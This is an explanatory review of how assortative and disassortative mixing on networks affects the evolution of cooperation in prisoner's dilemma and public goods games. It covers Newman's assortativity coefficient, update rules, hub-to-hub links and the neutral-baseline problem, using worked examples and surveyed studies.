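# Assortative and disassortative mixing and the evolution of cooperation in networked prisoner's dilemma and public goods games

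## What assortative mixing means, and how the games are played

Assortative mixing is the tendency of members of a network to link to others like themselves, and disassortative mixing is the tendency to link to others unlike themselves. In research on the evolution of cooperation, players on a network play a game against their neighbours and copy neighbours who earn more. Mixing matters because a player's links determine what it can earn and whom it can copy. The two standard games are the prisoner's dilemma, for two players, and the public goods game, for a group. In both, a cooperator pays a cost that benefits others, while a defector takes the benefit and pays nothing.

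Researchers disagree about which kind of mixing favours cooperation. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, note earlier claims that cooperation does better when the whole network is assortative, that it does better when the cooperators are assortative among themselves, and that it can survive in disassortative networks. Tanimoto (2013), in *Coevolutionary, coexisting learning and teaching agents model for prisoner's dilemma games*, let players change their links as well as their behaviour. Cooperation rose above its level on a fixed scale-free network (one in which most players have few neighbours and a few have very many), and the network that emerged was assortative. On networks with fixed links, Wang, Wang and Perc (2014), in *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation*, found that assortative mixing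 impeded cooperation. Disassortative mixing mostly did too, although strong disassortative mixing let cooperators survive slightly harsher payoffs. In *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* (2009), assortative mixing also inhibited cooperation in the public goods game. Tanimoto (2010), in *The effect of assortativity by degree on emerging cooperation*, found within one model that a mild dilemma went with an assortative network, while a severe one needed a disassortative network.

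Part of this dispute comes from using "assortative" in two senses. Linked players can be alike in how many neighbours they have or in how they behave, and a network can be strongly assortative in one sense and not at all in the other. The rest comes from differences in the game, how players count their earnings, and the rule they use to copy each other.

### Three quantities that share a name

A player's degree is the number of its neighbours. A hub has very many neighbours and a leaf has only one. Degree assortativity, $r$, is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link. Newman, in *Assortative mixing in networks* (2002), defined it and gave a form that one can work out link by link. If the network has $L$ links, and link $i$ joins players of degrees $j_i$ and $k_i$, then

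$$r=\frac{\frac1L\sum_i j_ik_i-\left[\frac1L\sum_i\frac12(j_i+k_i)\right]^2}{\frac1L\sum_i\frac12(j_i^2+k_i^2)-\left[\frac1L\sum_i\frac12(j_i+k_i)\right]^2}.$$

The coefficient $r$ ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when high-degree players tend to link to one another and negative when they tend to link to low-degree players. In a neutral network, where the degrees are given but the links are otherwise random, $r$ is close to 0.

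In a star with one hub and five leaves, every link joins a player of degree 5 to a player of degree 1. Averaged over the links, the product of the two degrees is 5, half their sum is 3 and half the sum of their squares is 13. That gives $r=(5-9)/(13-9)=-1$, the most disassortative value possible. In a line of eight players, five of the seven links join two players of degree 2, and the two end links join degree 1 to degree 2. The same three averages are 24/7, 13/7 and 25/7, so $r=-1/6$. The line is slightly disassortative because its two leaves never link to each other.

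Newman measured $r$ in real networks. It was positive for coauthorship among physicists (0.363), company directors (0.276) and film actors (0.208), and negative for the internet (−0.189) and a lake food web (−0.276). Social networks were mostly assortative, which is one reason the effect on cooperation matters. If assortative mixing by degree does harm cooperation, it would do so in the kind of network people live in.

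The measure is undefined in the common case where all players have the same degree, as on a ring or an endless grid, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. *Assortativity in Complex Networks* (Noldus and Van Mieghem, 2015) assigns such networks the value 1, but this is a convention and carries no information about who meets whom.

Strategy assortment, $a$, concerns behaviour. It is how much likelier a cooperator is than a defector to meet a cooperator:

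$$a=P(C\mid C)-P(C\mid D),$$

where $P(C\mid C)$ is the share of cooperators' links that lead to cooperators and $P(C\mid D)$ is the share of defectors' links that do. A link between two cooperators counts twice, once from each end. This is the same number that one gets by applying the coefficient for categories such as language or race, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks* (2003), introduced, to the two categories "cooperator" and "defector".

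In a line of eight players where players 1 to 4 cooperate and the others defect, the cooperators have seven link ends, six of which lead to cooperators. The defectors also have seven, one of which leads to a cooperator, so $a=6/7-1/7=5/7$. If cooperators and defectors alternate along the line instead, cooperators are linked only to defectors and defectors only to cooperators, so $a=-1$. The network is the same in both cases, so $r$ is −1/6 in both.

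Cooperator-only assortativity, $r_C$, depends on both the network's links and the players' strategies. Nath and colleagues compute it by deleting every defector along with its links and measuring degree assortativity in the remaining network. If only player 3 defects, the remaining cooperators form a pair (players 1 and 2) and a line of five (players 4 to 8), for which $r_C=+1/6$. This has the opposite sign from $r$ in the full line.

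| Players 1 to 8 | $r$ | $a$ | $r_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C D D D D | −1/6 | 5/7 | −1/2 |
| C D C D C D C D | −1/6 | −1 | undefined |
| C C D C C C C C | −1/6 | −1/6 | +1/6 |

On a fixed network $r$ never changes, whereas $a$ and $r_C$ change whenever a player switches strategy. Simulations usually start with strategies assigned at random, so $a$ is near 0, and any later assortment results from players copying each other. In *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks* (2012), for example, strategies start out uniformly random, and their final assortment depends on the network and the game. Finding high cooperation where $a$ or $r_C$ is high therefore doesn't show which causes the other. An experimenter can, however, set $r$ before the game starts and observe what follows.

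### The games, and why defection wins in most of them

In the two-player games, each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets the temptation $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The prisoner's dilemma has $T>1>P>S$. Most network studies simplify it. The weak prisoner's dilemma, used in *Dynamic-sensitive cooperation in the presence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2018), sets $P=S=0$, which leaves $T$ as the only parameter, usually between 1 and 2.

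The donation game is another special case, which *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* uses to introduce the problem. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give its partner a benefit $b$, with $b>c$, and a defector gives nothing. The snowdrift game changes one inequality, so that $S$ exceeds $P$. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

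| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defector against cooperator | Cooperator against defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | $P$ | $T$ | $S$, below $P$ |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | $T$ | 0 |
| Donation game | $b-c$ | 0 | $b$ | $-c$ |
| Snowdrift game | 1 | 0 | $T$ | $S$, between 0 and 1 |

A well-mixed population has no network: everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, so $a=0$. Let a fraction $x$ of the players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma a cooperator expects $x+(1-x)S$ and a defector expects $xT+(1-x)P$. The defector's lead is

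$$x(T-1)+(1-x)(P-S).$$

Both terms are positive for any $x$ between 0 and 1, so defectors always earn more. If players copy those who earn more, cooperation dies out. Kun and colleagues (2010) describe the puzzle that defectors can invade a population of cooperators but cooperators cannot spread among defectors, even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated.

In the donation game, a defector's lead is always $c$, because it saves the cost whoever its partner is. In the weak prisoner's dilemma the lead is $x(T-1)$, which shrinks as cooperators become rare. For example, put $b=3$ and $c=1$ and divide every payoff by 2, so that mutual cooperation pays 1, $T$ is 1.5 and $S$ is −0.5. The defector's lead in the donation game is then 0.5 at every $x$. In the weak game with the same $T$, it is 0.3 when 60% of players cooperate and 0.05 when 10% do. A cooperator surrounded by defectors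 also loses nothing in the weak game, because its payoff is zero. The weak game is therefore an easier test for cooperation, and results from it may not hold in games where $S$ is negative.

The snowdrift game comes out differently. With $P=0$, cooperators and defectors earn the same when

$$x=\frac{S}{T+S-1}.$$

Below that fraction cooperators earn more, and above it defectors do, so the two coexist. Half the population cooperates when $T=1.5$ and $S=0.5$, and a fifth when $T=1.8$ and $S=0.2$. Cooperation therefore survives without a network, though a network can raise or lower its level.

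In a public goods game, $n$ players form a group. Each cooperator puts 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor $M$ and shared equally among all $n$ players, including defectors. A cooperator gets back $M/n$ of its own contribution, so it loses $1-M/n$ by cooperating, whatever the others do. When $M$ is between 1 and $n$, each contribution benefits the group as a whole but leaves the contributor worse off. With $n=5$ and $M=3$, for example, five cooperators earn 2 each. If one of them defects, it earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4 each. If all defect, everyone earns 0. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet equally generous players on average, so defectors earn $1-M/n$ more and take over, as in the prisoner's dilemma. On a network, a player usually belongs to several overlapping groups, which makes its earnings more complicated.

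### Counting payoffs and copying neighbours

In each round, a player on a network plays a game with each of its neighbours. Its accumulated payoff is the sum of its payoffs from these games, and its averaged payoff is that sum divided by the number of games. If everyone cooperates on the star with five leaves, the hub accumulates 5 and each leaf 1, but all six players average 1. If only the hub defects, at $T=1.5$, it accumulates 7.5 and averages 1.5. Accumulated payoffs therefore give hubs an advantage just for having more links, and averaging removes that advantage.

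The update rule turns payoffs into behaviour. Two rules dominate the simulations, and in both a player $i$ picks one neighbour $j$ at random and compares payoffs. Under proportional imitation, which Nath and colleagues use with accumulated payoffs $\Pi$, player $i$ copies only a neighbour who earned more, with probability

$$\frac{\Pi_j-\Pi_i}{(T-S)\,\max(k_i,k_j)}.$$

Here $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the degrees of the two neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma with $P=0$, the gap between their payoffs can't exceed the denominator, so the probability never exceeds 1. On a star with a defecting hub and five cooperating leaves, the hub earns 7.5 and each leaf earns 0. The denominator is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, so a leaf copies the hub with probability 1. Once four leaves have become defectors, the hub earns only 1.5, and the last cooperator copies it with probability 0.2 per round.

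The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics, also allows mistakes. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, player $i$ copies $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[(\Pi_i-\Pi_j)/K]}.$$

The constant $K$ sets the noise and is usually 0.1. At that value, a player copies a neighbour with an equal payoff half the time, one who is ahead by 0.1 73% of the time, and one who is behind by 0.1 27% of the time. When the gap is 1, the player almost always copies a neighbour who is ahead and almost never copies one who is behind.

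The two rules can give very different results for hubs. Suppose two linked hubs have 50 neighbours each, $T$ is 1.5 and $S$ is 0, and one hub has accumulated 1 more than the other, a difference equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation with one neighbour. If the poorer hub picks the richer one, it copies it almost surely under the Fermi rule at $K=0.1$, but with probability 1/75 under proportional imitation. On the same network with the same payoffs, a cooperating hub can therefore keep cooperating under proportional imitation but switch to defection within a few rounds under the Fermi rule.

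The timing of updates also varies. Nath and colleagues let all players update at once, whereas Wang and colleagues pick one player at a time at random, so that each gets one chance per step on average.

Mathematical work often uses death-birth updating instead. A random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness, which is a baseline plus some multiple of payoff. If the neighbours are a cooperator with fitness 1.2 and two defectors with fitness 1.0 and 0.8, a cooperator fills the place with probability 1.2/3, or 40%, compared with a third by pure chance. The dead player's own payoff does not affect the outcome, and the competing neighbours may not be linked to one another. When a player with only one neighbour dies, that neighbour fills the place whatever either of them earned. Proofs usually assume weak selection, the limit in which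 payoffs change these chances only slightly. The Fermi rule reaches a similar limit when $K$ is large, since every copying probability then approaches one half.

### Changing the mixing while every player keeps its degree

Hubs alone can change how much cooperation survives, so testing whether $r$ matters requires varying it while holding every player's degree fixed. The standard method is a rewiring step from Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov's *Construction and properties of assortative random networks*. The step picks two links at random and ranks the four players at their ends by degree. With probability $p$, it replaces the two links with one joining the two highest-degree players and one joining the two lowest-degree players. Otherwise, it re-pairs the four at random. If either new link already exists, the step is discarded and another pair of links is drawn. Each player loses one link and gains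 one, so no degree changes, and many repetitions make the network assortative to an extent that $p$ controls. For disassortative mixing, the step instead joins the highest-ranked player to the lowest-ranked and the middle two to each other.

On the line of eight, a single step can raise $r$ from −1/6 to 1. Suppose the step picks the two end links, 1–2 and 7–8. Players 1 and 8 have degree 1 and players 2 and 7 have degree 2, so the new links are 1–8 and 2–7. The line becomes a separate pair and a ring of six, and every player keeps its degree.

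Wang and colleagues grow a scale-free network and apply the method to it twice. They first rewire it to remove the correlations that growth produces in a network of finite size. They then rewire it to reach a chosen level of mixing between −0.3 and 0.3, where they say most real networks fall.

Assortativity values are not always comparable across papers. Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov use Newman's coefficient for categories instead of $r$ and treat each degree as a separate category, so their measure counts only links between players with exactly the same degree. A link between hubs with 50 and 51 neighbours raises $r$ but adds nothing to this coefficient.

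Rewiring also changes more than the degree correlation. It split the eight-player line into two pieces, and no behaviour can spread between them. On a scale-free network of 100,000 players, Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov found that the average distance between players grew about a hundredfold as mixing approached its assortative maximum, and that the number of closed triangles also rose. Their fitted curve implies that distances already grow by roughly half when the coefficient for categories rises from 0 to 0.3. A change in cooperation after rewiring may therefore come from longer paths or extra triangles, and an experimenter who reports only $r$ cannot separate these effects from the effect of linking hubs to hubs.

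## Links between hubs in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Scale-Free Networks Provide a Unifying Framework for the Emergence of Cooperation* (2005), Santos and Pacheco studied a weak prisoner's dilemma in which players accumulate payoffs and copy each other by proportional imitation. Where all players had similar numbers of neighbours, cooperation collapsed at fairly low temptations. But in scale-free networks that grow one player at a time, with each newcomer tending to link to players who already have many neighbours, cooperation was the dominant behaviour across the whole range of temptations from 1 to 2. This finding led to interest in degree mixing, and researchers later asked whether the success of cooperation depends on the links between hubs.

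### How a defecting hub destroys its own income

When payoffs are added up over all of a player's games, a hub usually earns more than its neighbours whether it cooperates or defects, so its neighbours tend to copy it. Being copied raises a cooperating hub's payoff, because its neighbours become cooperators, but lowers a defecting hub's payoff, because its neighbours become defectors.

A hub with ten leaves, five of them cooperating, earns 7.5 at $T=1.5$ if it defects. Each cooperating leaf earns nothing and copies the hub with probability 7.5/15, or 0.5, per round. Each leaf that switches to defection lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5, until it reaches zero. If the hub cooperates instead, it earns 5. Each defecting leaf earns 1.5 and copies the hub with probability 3.5/15, or about 0.23, per round. Each leaf that switches to cooperation raises the hub's payoff by 1, until it reaches 10.

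A cooperating hub needs at least two cooperating neighbours to convert its defecting leaves. With only one cooperating leaf, the hub earns 1 while each defecting leaf earns 1.5 from it, so no defecting leaf copies the hub and the hub may copy one of them. With two cooperating neighbours, the hub earns 2, which is more than any of its defecting leaves can earn while $T$ is below 2, so the remaining leaves gradually switch to cooperation.

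The contest between a cooperating and a defecting player of any size follows the same logic. Suppose the cooperator has degree $k_C$ and a share $q_C$ of its neighbours cooperate, while the defector has degree $k_D$ and share $q_D$. In the weak game the cooperator earns more when

$$k_C\,q_C > T\,k_D\,q_D.$$

Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, analysed the special case in which everyone has the same share of cooperating neighbours. A cooperator can then convert a defector only if its degree is more than $T$ times the defector's. At $T=1.5$, a cooperating hub with 60 neighbours can convert defectors with fewer than 40, while a defecting hub with 60 neighbours can convert cooperators with fewer than 90. A cooperator can therefore convert a defector of equal degree only if it has a larger share of cooperating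 neighbours. This difference arises when a defecting hub's neighbours turn to defection and a cooperating hub's neighbours turn to cooperation. The equal-share approximation omits this difference, and it failed to reproduce the simulated level of cooperation when strategies started at random. It worked when cooperators started on the best-connected players.

Cooperators must therefore occupy some hubs early on. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, used 20 million simulations to measure whether the number of cooperators tended to rise or fall from each starting share. On networks where everyone has four neighbours, the population drifted towards a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. On grown scale-free networks, cooperators declined if their share was below a threshold, because scattered cooperators could not reach the hubs. Above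 the threshold, they occupied the hubs and spread to nearly everyone. The threshold rose with the temptation to defect.

### Two hubs that share a link

Now suppose two linked hubs have ten leaves each, so each hub has 11 neighbours. Five of each hub's leaves cooperate. One hub cooperates and the other defects, and $T$ is again 1.5. The defecting hub earns 1.5 from each of its five cooperating leaves and from the other hub, for a total of 6 × 1.5 = 9. The cooperating hub earns 1 from each of its five cooperating leaves and nothing from the defecting hub, for a total of 5.

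If the cooperating hub compares itself with the defecting hub, it copies the defecting hub with probability (9 − 5)/(1.5 × 11), or about 0.24. But it makes this comparison only once in 11 rounds on average, so its chance of switching to defection in a given round is about 0.02. A cooperating leaf of the defecting hub earns nothing and has no other neighbor to compare itself with, so it copies its hub with probability 9/16.5, or about 0.55, in every round.

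The leaves therefore switch strategy long before the cooperating hub is likely to. On average, the defecting hub loses 2.7 of its five cooperating leaves in the first round, which cuts its payoff to about 4.9. The cooperating hub wins over about one defecting leaf, which raises its payoff to about 6, so it already earns more than the defecting hub. Over the whole episode, the cooperating hub's risk of converting stays between 2% and 3%. Once all its leaves defect, the defecting hub earns only 1.5, the payoff from its rival. The cooperating hub earns 10 once all ten of its leaves cooperate, and the defecting hub then copies it with a chance of about 5% per round.

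That conversion does not restore cooperation in the second star, though. The newly cooperating hub has ten defecting leaves and earns 1, from the other hub, while each leaf earns 1.5 by exploiting it. None of the leaves copies the hub, and the hub may return to defection by copying one of them. A cooperating hub needs two cooperating neighbours, and this one has only the other hub.

### The same hubs with more links between them

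Adding links between hubs changes both parts of this account. Three copies of the two-hub network have six hubs and 60 leaves, with three hubs cooperating and three defecting. Rewiring them can link every hub to every other hub without changing any node's degree. Each hub loses four of its ten leaves, two cooperating and two defecting, and the 24 detached leaves are linked to one another in pairs. Degree assortativity rises from −0.91 to −0.15. Every hub still has 11 neighbours, and starting incomes are still 9 for a defecting hub and 5 for a cooperating one.

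| At $T=1.5$ | Three separate pairs of hubs | Six hubs, all linked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves per hub | 10 | 6 |
| Defecting hubs next to each cooperating hub | 1 | 3 |
| Chance per round that a cooperating hub defects, at the start | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| Defecting hub's income once its leaves have turned | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Cooperating hub's income once its leaves all cooperate | 10 | 8 |
| Income of a defecting hub that then switches to cooperation | 1 | 3 |

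The danger to a cooperating hub triples, because it now picks a defecting hub in three rounds out of 11. The punishment for defecting also weakens. A defecting hub turns its leaves into defectors as fast as before, but it keeps earning from the three cooperating hubs, because hubs convert far more slowly than leaves. At $T=1.9$ it would still collect 5.7 after losing every cooperating leaf, more than the 5 that a cooperating hub has at the start. The defecting hub falls behind only after the cooperating hubs have converted leaves of their own to cooperation.

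Links between hubs help in the last row, where a hub that switches to cooperation earns 3 from the three hubs that already cooperate. This is twice what its defecting leaves earn, so they begin to copy it. The links therefore make it easier for a cooperating hub to turn to defection, but also easier for cooperation to return to a star that has lost it.

When degrees are fixed, each extra link between hubs removes two low-degree players' links to hubs, so hubs lose low-degree neighbors as assortative mixing joins them together. Leaves that lose their hubs can end up paired with each other. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 1.5, and the cooperator is certain to defect in the next round. Neither leaf is linked to a hub, so no hub can bring the pair back to cooperation.

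These networks are simpler than the simulated ones in one respect. Poncela and colleagues, for instance, used networks with an average degree of 4, where each newcomer brings two links, so there are no leaves. A player with two neighbours can sit between two hubs and carry a strategy from one to the other, so hubs without a direct link are only partly isolated.

### Evidence that isolated hubs protect cooperation

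In *Roles of mixing patterns in cooperation on a scale-free networked game* (2007), Rong, Li and Wang rewired a grown scale-free network towards assortative or disassortative degree mixing and compared how well cooperation survived. A grown network of this kind already has some correlations before rewiring, which Wang and colleagues removed in later work.

Assortative mixing lowered cooperation. According to the summary in *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* (2008), disassortative mixing raised cooperation when the temptation to defect was very large, but lowered the share of cooperators at moderate temptations when copying was noisy.

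Rong, Li and Wang attributed the difference to the links between hubs. In an assortative network, hubs are closely connected to each other, so a defecting hub can reach the cooperating ones, and the cooperators lose the mutual support that sustained them. In a disassortative network, few hubs are directly linked, so cooperating hubs can keep their strategy and escape extinction, and the players around them have a cooperator to copy. The worked example fits the account of assortative networks, since a cooperating hub's risk grew with the number of defecting hubs next to it. *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* also traced the harm to a defecting hub's effect on another hub, in this case through group interactions.

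The same isolation also shields defecting hubs. A defecting hub with no cooperating hub beside it never meets a high-earning cooperator to copy, even after all its neighbours have switched to defection and its payoff has dropped to zero. Some parts of the network may therefore keep defecting when links to cooperating hubs would have restored cooperation. This would explain why Rong, Li and Wang found a lower share of cooperators under disassortative mixing at moderate temptations. At those temptations, cooperating hubs need little protection, but the failure to convert defecting hubs still reduces cooperation. At very high temptations, the protection matters more.

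Nath and colleagues measured cooperation among hubs, which they defined as players whose degree exceeded the average by more than one standard deviation. Their networks each had 1,024 players and the same set of degrees, but differed in how densely the hubs were linked. At $T=1.31$, the share of hubs that cooperated fell as the links between hubs became denser, and most hubs defected in the networks with the densest links. This is what one would expect if defection spreads from hub to hub, although the count alone does not show which players led others to defect.

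To look at a single conversion, they also built a network of ten players and 13 links in which a defecting hub and a cooperating hub share a link. At a temptation of only 1.01, the cooperating hub copies the defecting hub with probability 0.207 if it picks that hub. In a less assortative network with the same numbers of players and links, the cooperating hub never adopts defection. The probability of 0.207 is close to the 0.24 in the two-hub example. Both assume that the defecting hub has already been picked, so the risk in an actual round is much smaller for a hub with many neighbours, and it grows with each further defecting hub among them.

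### Evidence that links between hubs spread cooperation

Santos and Pacheco had drawn the opposite conclusion. When they randomised the links of a grown network in simulations, which removed many of the links between hubs, cooperation fell notably, though it remained above its level on networks without hubs. In *Graph topology plays a determinant role in the evolution of cooperation* (2006), Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco argued that direct links between hubs are sufficient to sustain cooperation. These links form naturally as a network grows, because the oldest players collect the most neighbours and, having joined when the network was small, are also likely to be neighbours of each other.

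Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, compared the two kinds of network over a much wider range of games, varying $T$ from 0 to 2 and $S$ from −1 to 1 on networks of 10,000 players with accumulated payoffs. Both scale-free networks had the same degree distribution, but one had purely random links and the other had grown in the usual way. Cooperators did better on the grown network in every dilemma. In the snowdrift game they eliminated defectors, and in the prisoner's dilemma they survived at more negative values of $S$ than on the random network. The results held for populations from 100 to 100,000.

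Santos and colleagues argue that cooperators protect themselves by clustering, so that they play mostly with each other, but random long-range links break up the clusters and let defectors in. In a grown network, the hubs form a compact group. If cooperators occupy the hubs, as Santos and colleagues report they did in simulations, the best-connected players all support one another. This condition matters because, in the six-hub example, a fully cooperating group of hubs earns more than any member could alone, while a divided group exposes each cooperating hub to several defectors.

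To study how randomising a network affects cooperators, Poncela and colleagues rewired grown networks of 4,000 players, removing all correlations but keeping every player's degree. They ran 1,000 simulations at each temptation value. Once a run had settled, they followed it for another 10,000 rounds and sorted players into those who always cooperated, those who always defected and those who switched. Earlier work on grown networks had found the constant cooperators in a single connected cluster that contained the hubs. In the randomised networks, constant cooperators were very few and sometimes formed several clusters. Players who switched supplied most of the cooperation at temptation values between 1.2 and 1.9.

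Poncela and colleagues attribute this to the loss of links between hubs, since a fragmented group of cooperators has fewer sources of payoff and a longer border with defectors. The pattern fits that explanation, but fragmentation accompanies a decline in cooperation whatever its cause. High-degree players were still the most likely to cooperate in the randomised networks, so cooperators had not lost the hubs.

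Two other comparisons suggest the same conclusion. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) used a scale-free network with negative correlations between the ages of linked players, so that old hubs no longer tend to be neighbours. It found less cooperation there than in the usual grown network. However, the two networks grow by different procedures, so they may differ in more than their hub links. Devlin and Treloar (2009), in *Cooperation in an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma on networks with degree-degree correlations*, found that grown networks also supported more cooperation than randomised versions with identical degrees.

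The two camps made different comparisons, which resolves part of the contradiction. Santos and colleagues compared a grown network with a random one. Hubs in the grown network are linked to each other and also to a great many low-degree neighbours, who follow them. Rong, Li and Wang compared networks that differed in degree assortativity. In the most assortative of these, hubs are linked mainly to other hubs and low-degree players mainly to each other, so the hubs have many fewer low-degree neighbours to earn payoffs from and to lead.

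*Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* studies players who gain links without losing any. The players sit on a regular grid and are of two types, one of them "distinguished". Temporary long-range links between distinguished players promoted cooperation substantially, and worked best when they were rare. Because no player gives up a follower, the model separates the benefit of contact between influential players from the loss of followers that rewiring with fixed degrees causes. The results also suggest that a little contact is enough for cooperation to spread between distinguished players, and that more contact mainly gives defection extra routes to spread.

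### A larger share of cooperators, or survival at higher temptation

When researchers say that a network "promotes cooperation", they can mean that it raises the level of cooperation, which is the share of players who cooperate at a given temptation, or its persistence, which is the highest temptation at which any cooperators survive. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if one network had 90% cooperators at $T=1.2$ and none at $T=1.8$, while another had 60% and 15% at the same temptations, the first would have a higher level of cooperation at $T=1.2$ but less persistence.

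Rong, Li and Wang found that, compared with the original network, disassortative mixing reduced cooperation at moderate temptations and increased it at very high ones. Assortative mixing did worse in their comparison and did not help cooperation at any temptation.

Whether cooperation persists also depends on which payoff an experimenter makes harsher. Santos and colleagues found that on scale-free networks a negative $S$ threatened cooperation much more than a high $T$ did. Their evidence that links between hubs help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore mainly that cooperators survive at more negative $S$, whereas the evidence for isolated hubs is that cooperators survive at higher $T$. Studies that fix $S$ at 0 cannot detect the advantage of hub links at negative $S$. At $S=-0.5$, each defecting neighbour would take half a point from a cooperating hub, so a hub with ten defecting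 neighbours would need more than five cooperating ones to keep its payoff above zero.

Average cooperation can also hide how individual runs ended. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs on grown networks of 1,000 players, with $T=1.25$ and $S=-0.25$, that both began with half the players cooperating. One ended with everyone cooperating and the other with everyone defecting. When runs end like this, an average of 50% means that half the populations became fully cooperative and the other half fully defecting. In the randomised networks that Poncela and colleagues studied, the same average would come largely from players switching between cooperation and defection within each population.

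If populations end in full cooperation or full defection, a rise in average cooperation means that cooperators took over the hubs more often at the start. If populations stay mixed, it may mean that isolated hubs keep cooperating while much of the network around them defects. Links between hubs would help cooperation in the first case, once enough hubs cooperate, but would threaten the isolated cooperating hubs in the second.

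## The neutral baseline and the peak at intermediate mixing

The studies that disagree about links between hubs also use different baselines. Rong, Li and Wang measured the effect of mixing relative to a grown network, whereas Santos and Pacheco, and later Poncela and colleagues, compared grown networks with randomised ones. The choice matters because grown networks contain degree correlations. Researchers often assume these networks are neutral because their degree assortativity, $r$, is close to 0, but the correlations barely affect $r$.

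### Why an r near zero does not make a network neutral

In the usual growth procedure, called preferential attachment, newcomers favour well-connected players. Bertotti and Modanese (2018), in *The Bass diffusion model on finite Barabasi-Albert networks*, calculated $r$ for such networks with about 10,000 players. It was −0.104 when each newcomer brings one link, −0.089 with two links and −0.065 with five. In a neutral network, the average degree of a player's neighbours would be the same whatever the player's own degree. In the grown networks, this average falls with degree among low-degree players, which is disassortative, and then rises slightly among high-degree ones, which is slightly assortative. One coefficient cannot describe both patterns. *Link-space formalism for network analysis* (2007) describes the same initial fall, but there the average levels off instead of rising.

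Litvak and van der Hofstad (2012), in *Uncovering disassortativity in large scale-free networks*, explain where the correlation comes from and why $r$ hides it. Most of an old hub's links come from players who joined late and have few neighbours, so the degrees at the two ends of a link are negatively related. But $r$ shrinks towards 0 as a scale-free network grows, however disassortative its links are. When the degrees are fixed, Newman's formula reduces to

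$$r=\frac{s-A}{B-A},\qquad s=\sum_{\text{links}}jk,\qquad A=\frac1L\Big(\sum_i\tfrac12k_i^2\Big)^2,\qquad B=\sum_i\tfrac12k_i^3,$$

where $j$ and $k$ are the degrees at the two ends of a link and $k_i$ is the degree of player $i$. Only $s$ depends on who is linked to whom. Since $s$ cannot be negative, $r$ cannot fall below $-A/(B-A)$, a floor that depends on the degrees alone. The largest hubs dominate $B$, because it adds up cubes, and $B$ outgrows $A$ as the network gets bigger.

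The effect is large at the sizes that simulations use. In a network of $N$ players where each newcomer brings two links, the $i$-th player to join ends up with roughly $2\sqrt{N/i}$ neighbours. For 1,024 players, this gives $A\approx118{,}000$ and $B\approx334{,}000$, so the floor is about −0.55. For 10,000 players, $A$ is about 1.9 million, $B$ is about 10.4 million and the floor is −0.23. An $r$ of −0.2 is therefore moderate in the small network but close to the limit in the large one. Bertotti and Modanese cite a rewiring experiment on grown networks of 10,000 players that reached an $r$ of 0.5 but got no lower than −0.15.

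To test $r$, Litvak and van der Hofstad took random scale-free networks and placed an extra node in the middle of every link. Every original node is then linked only to nodes of degree 2, so the network is equally and strongly disassortative at any size. But $r$ approached 0 as the network grew, while a rank correlation, which uses each degree's rank instead of its value, stayed near −0.75. They recommend the rank correlation for comparing networks of different sizes. It was also consistently negative in networks grown by preferential attachment.

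These findings weaken the conclusions of experiments that rewire a grown network to measure the effect of adding correlations. Devlin and Treloar make this criticism of Rong, Li and Wang, whose starting network was already correlated. Each rewiring step mixed new correlations with old ones, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of either. According to Devlin and Treloar, Pusch, Weber and Porto (2008) took up the problem using networks in which the average degree of a player's neighbours rises or falls steadily with the player's own degree. That left open the effect of the correlations in grown networks, where this average changes direction as the player's degree increases.

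### Grown networks and their randomised twins

Devlin and Treloar answered that question by pairing each grown network with a neutral counterpart. They generated 64 networks of 10,000 players with a procedure that blends preferential attachment and random linking. Some networks had very large hubs and others had almost none, and the average degree was 4 in half and 6 in the rest. To make each counterpart, they kept the network's list of degrees, discarded its links and drew new ones at random.

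They measured heterogeneity by how much better connected a player's neighbour is than the player. Pick a player at random, then pick one of its neighbours at random. If the average degree in the network is $\langle k\rangle$ and the average degree of neighbours picked in this way is $k_{\text{nb}}$, the relative excess is

$$\nu=\frac{k_{\text{nb}}-\langle k\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}.$$

On the star with five leaves, the average degree is 10/6, or 1.67. Each of the five leaves has one neighbour, of degree 5, and the hub's neighbours all have degree 1. Averaged over the six players, the neighbours' degree is therefore (5 × 5 + 1)/6 = 4.33, and $\nu=1.6$. If players with these same degrees were linked at random, $k_{\text{nb}}$ would be the sum of the squared degrees divided by the sum of the degrees, which is 30/10 = 3, and $\nu$ would be 0.8. Disassortative links raise $\nu$ because they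 give low-degree players, who are the majority, well-connected neighbours.

In one pair of networks with an average degree of 4, $\nu$ was 3.375 in the grown network and 2.80 in its twin, so neighbours had an average of 17.5 links in the first and 15.2 in the second. Players played the weak prisoner's dilemma with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation. Devlin and Treloar ran 100 simulations of 10,000 rounds at each of 20 temptations from 1.05 to 2, and averaged the share of cooperators over the last 1,000 rounds. Cooperators did significantly better in the grown network. The grown network also supported more cooperation in a pair where $\nu$ differed by only 0.081 (0.902 against 0.821).

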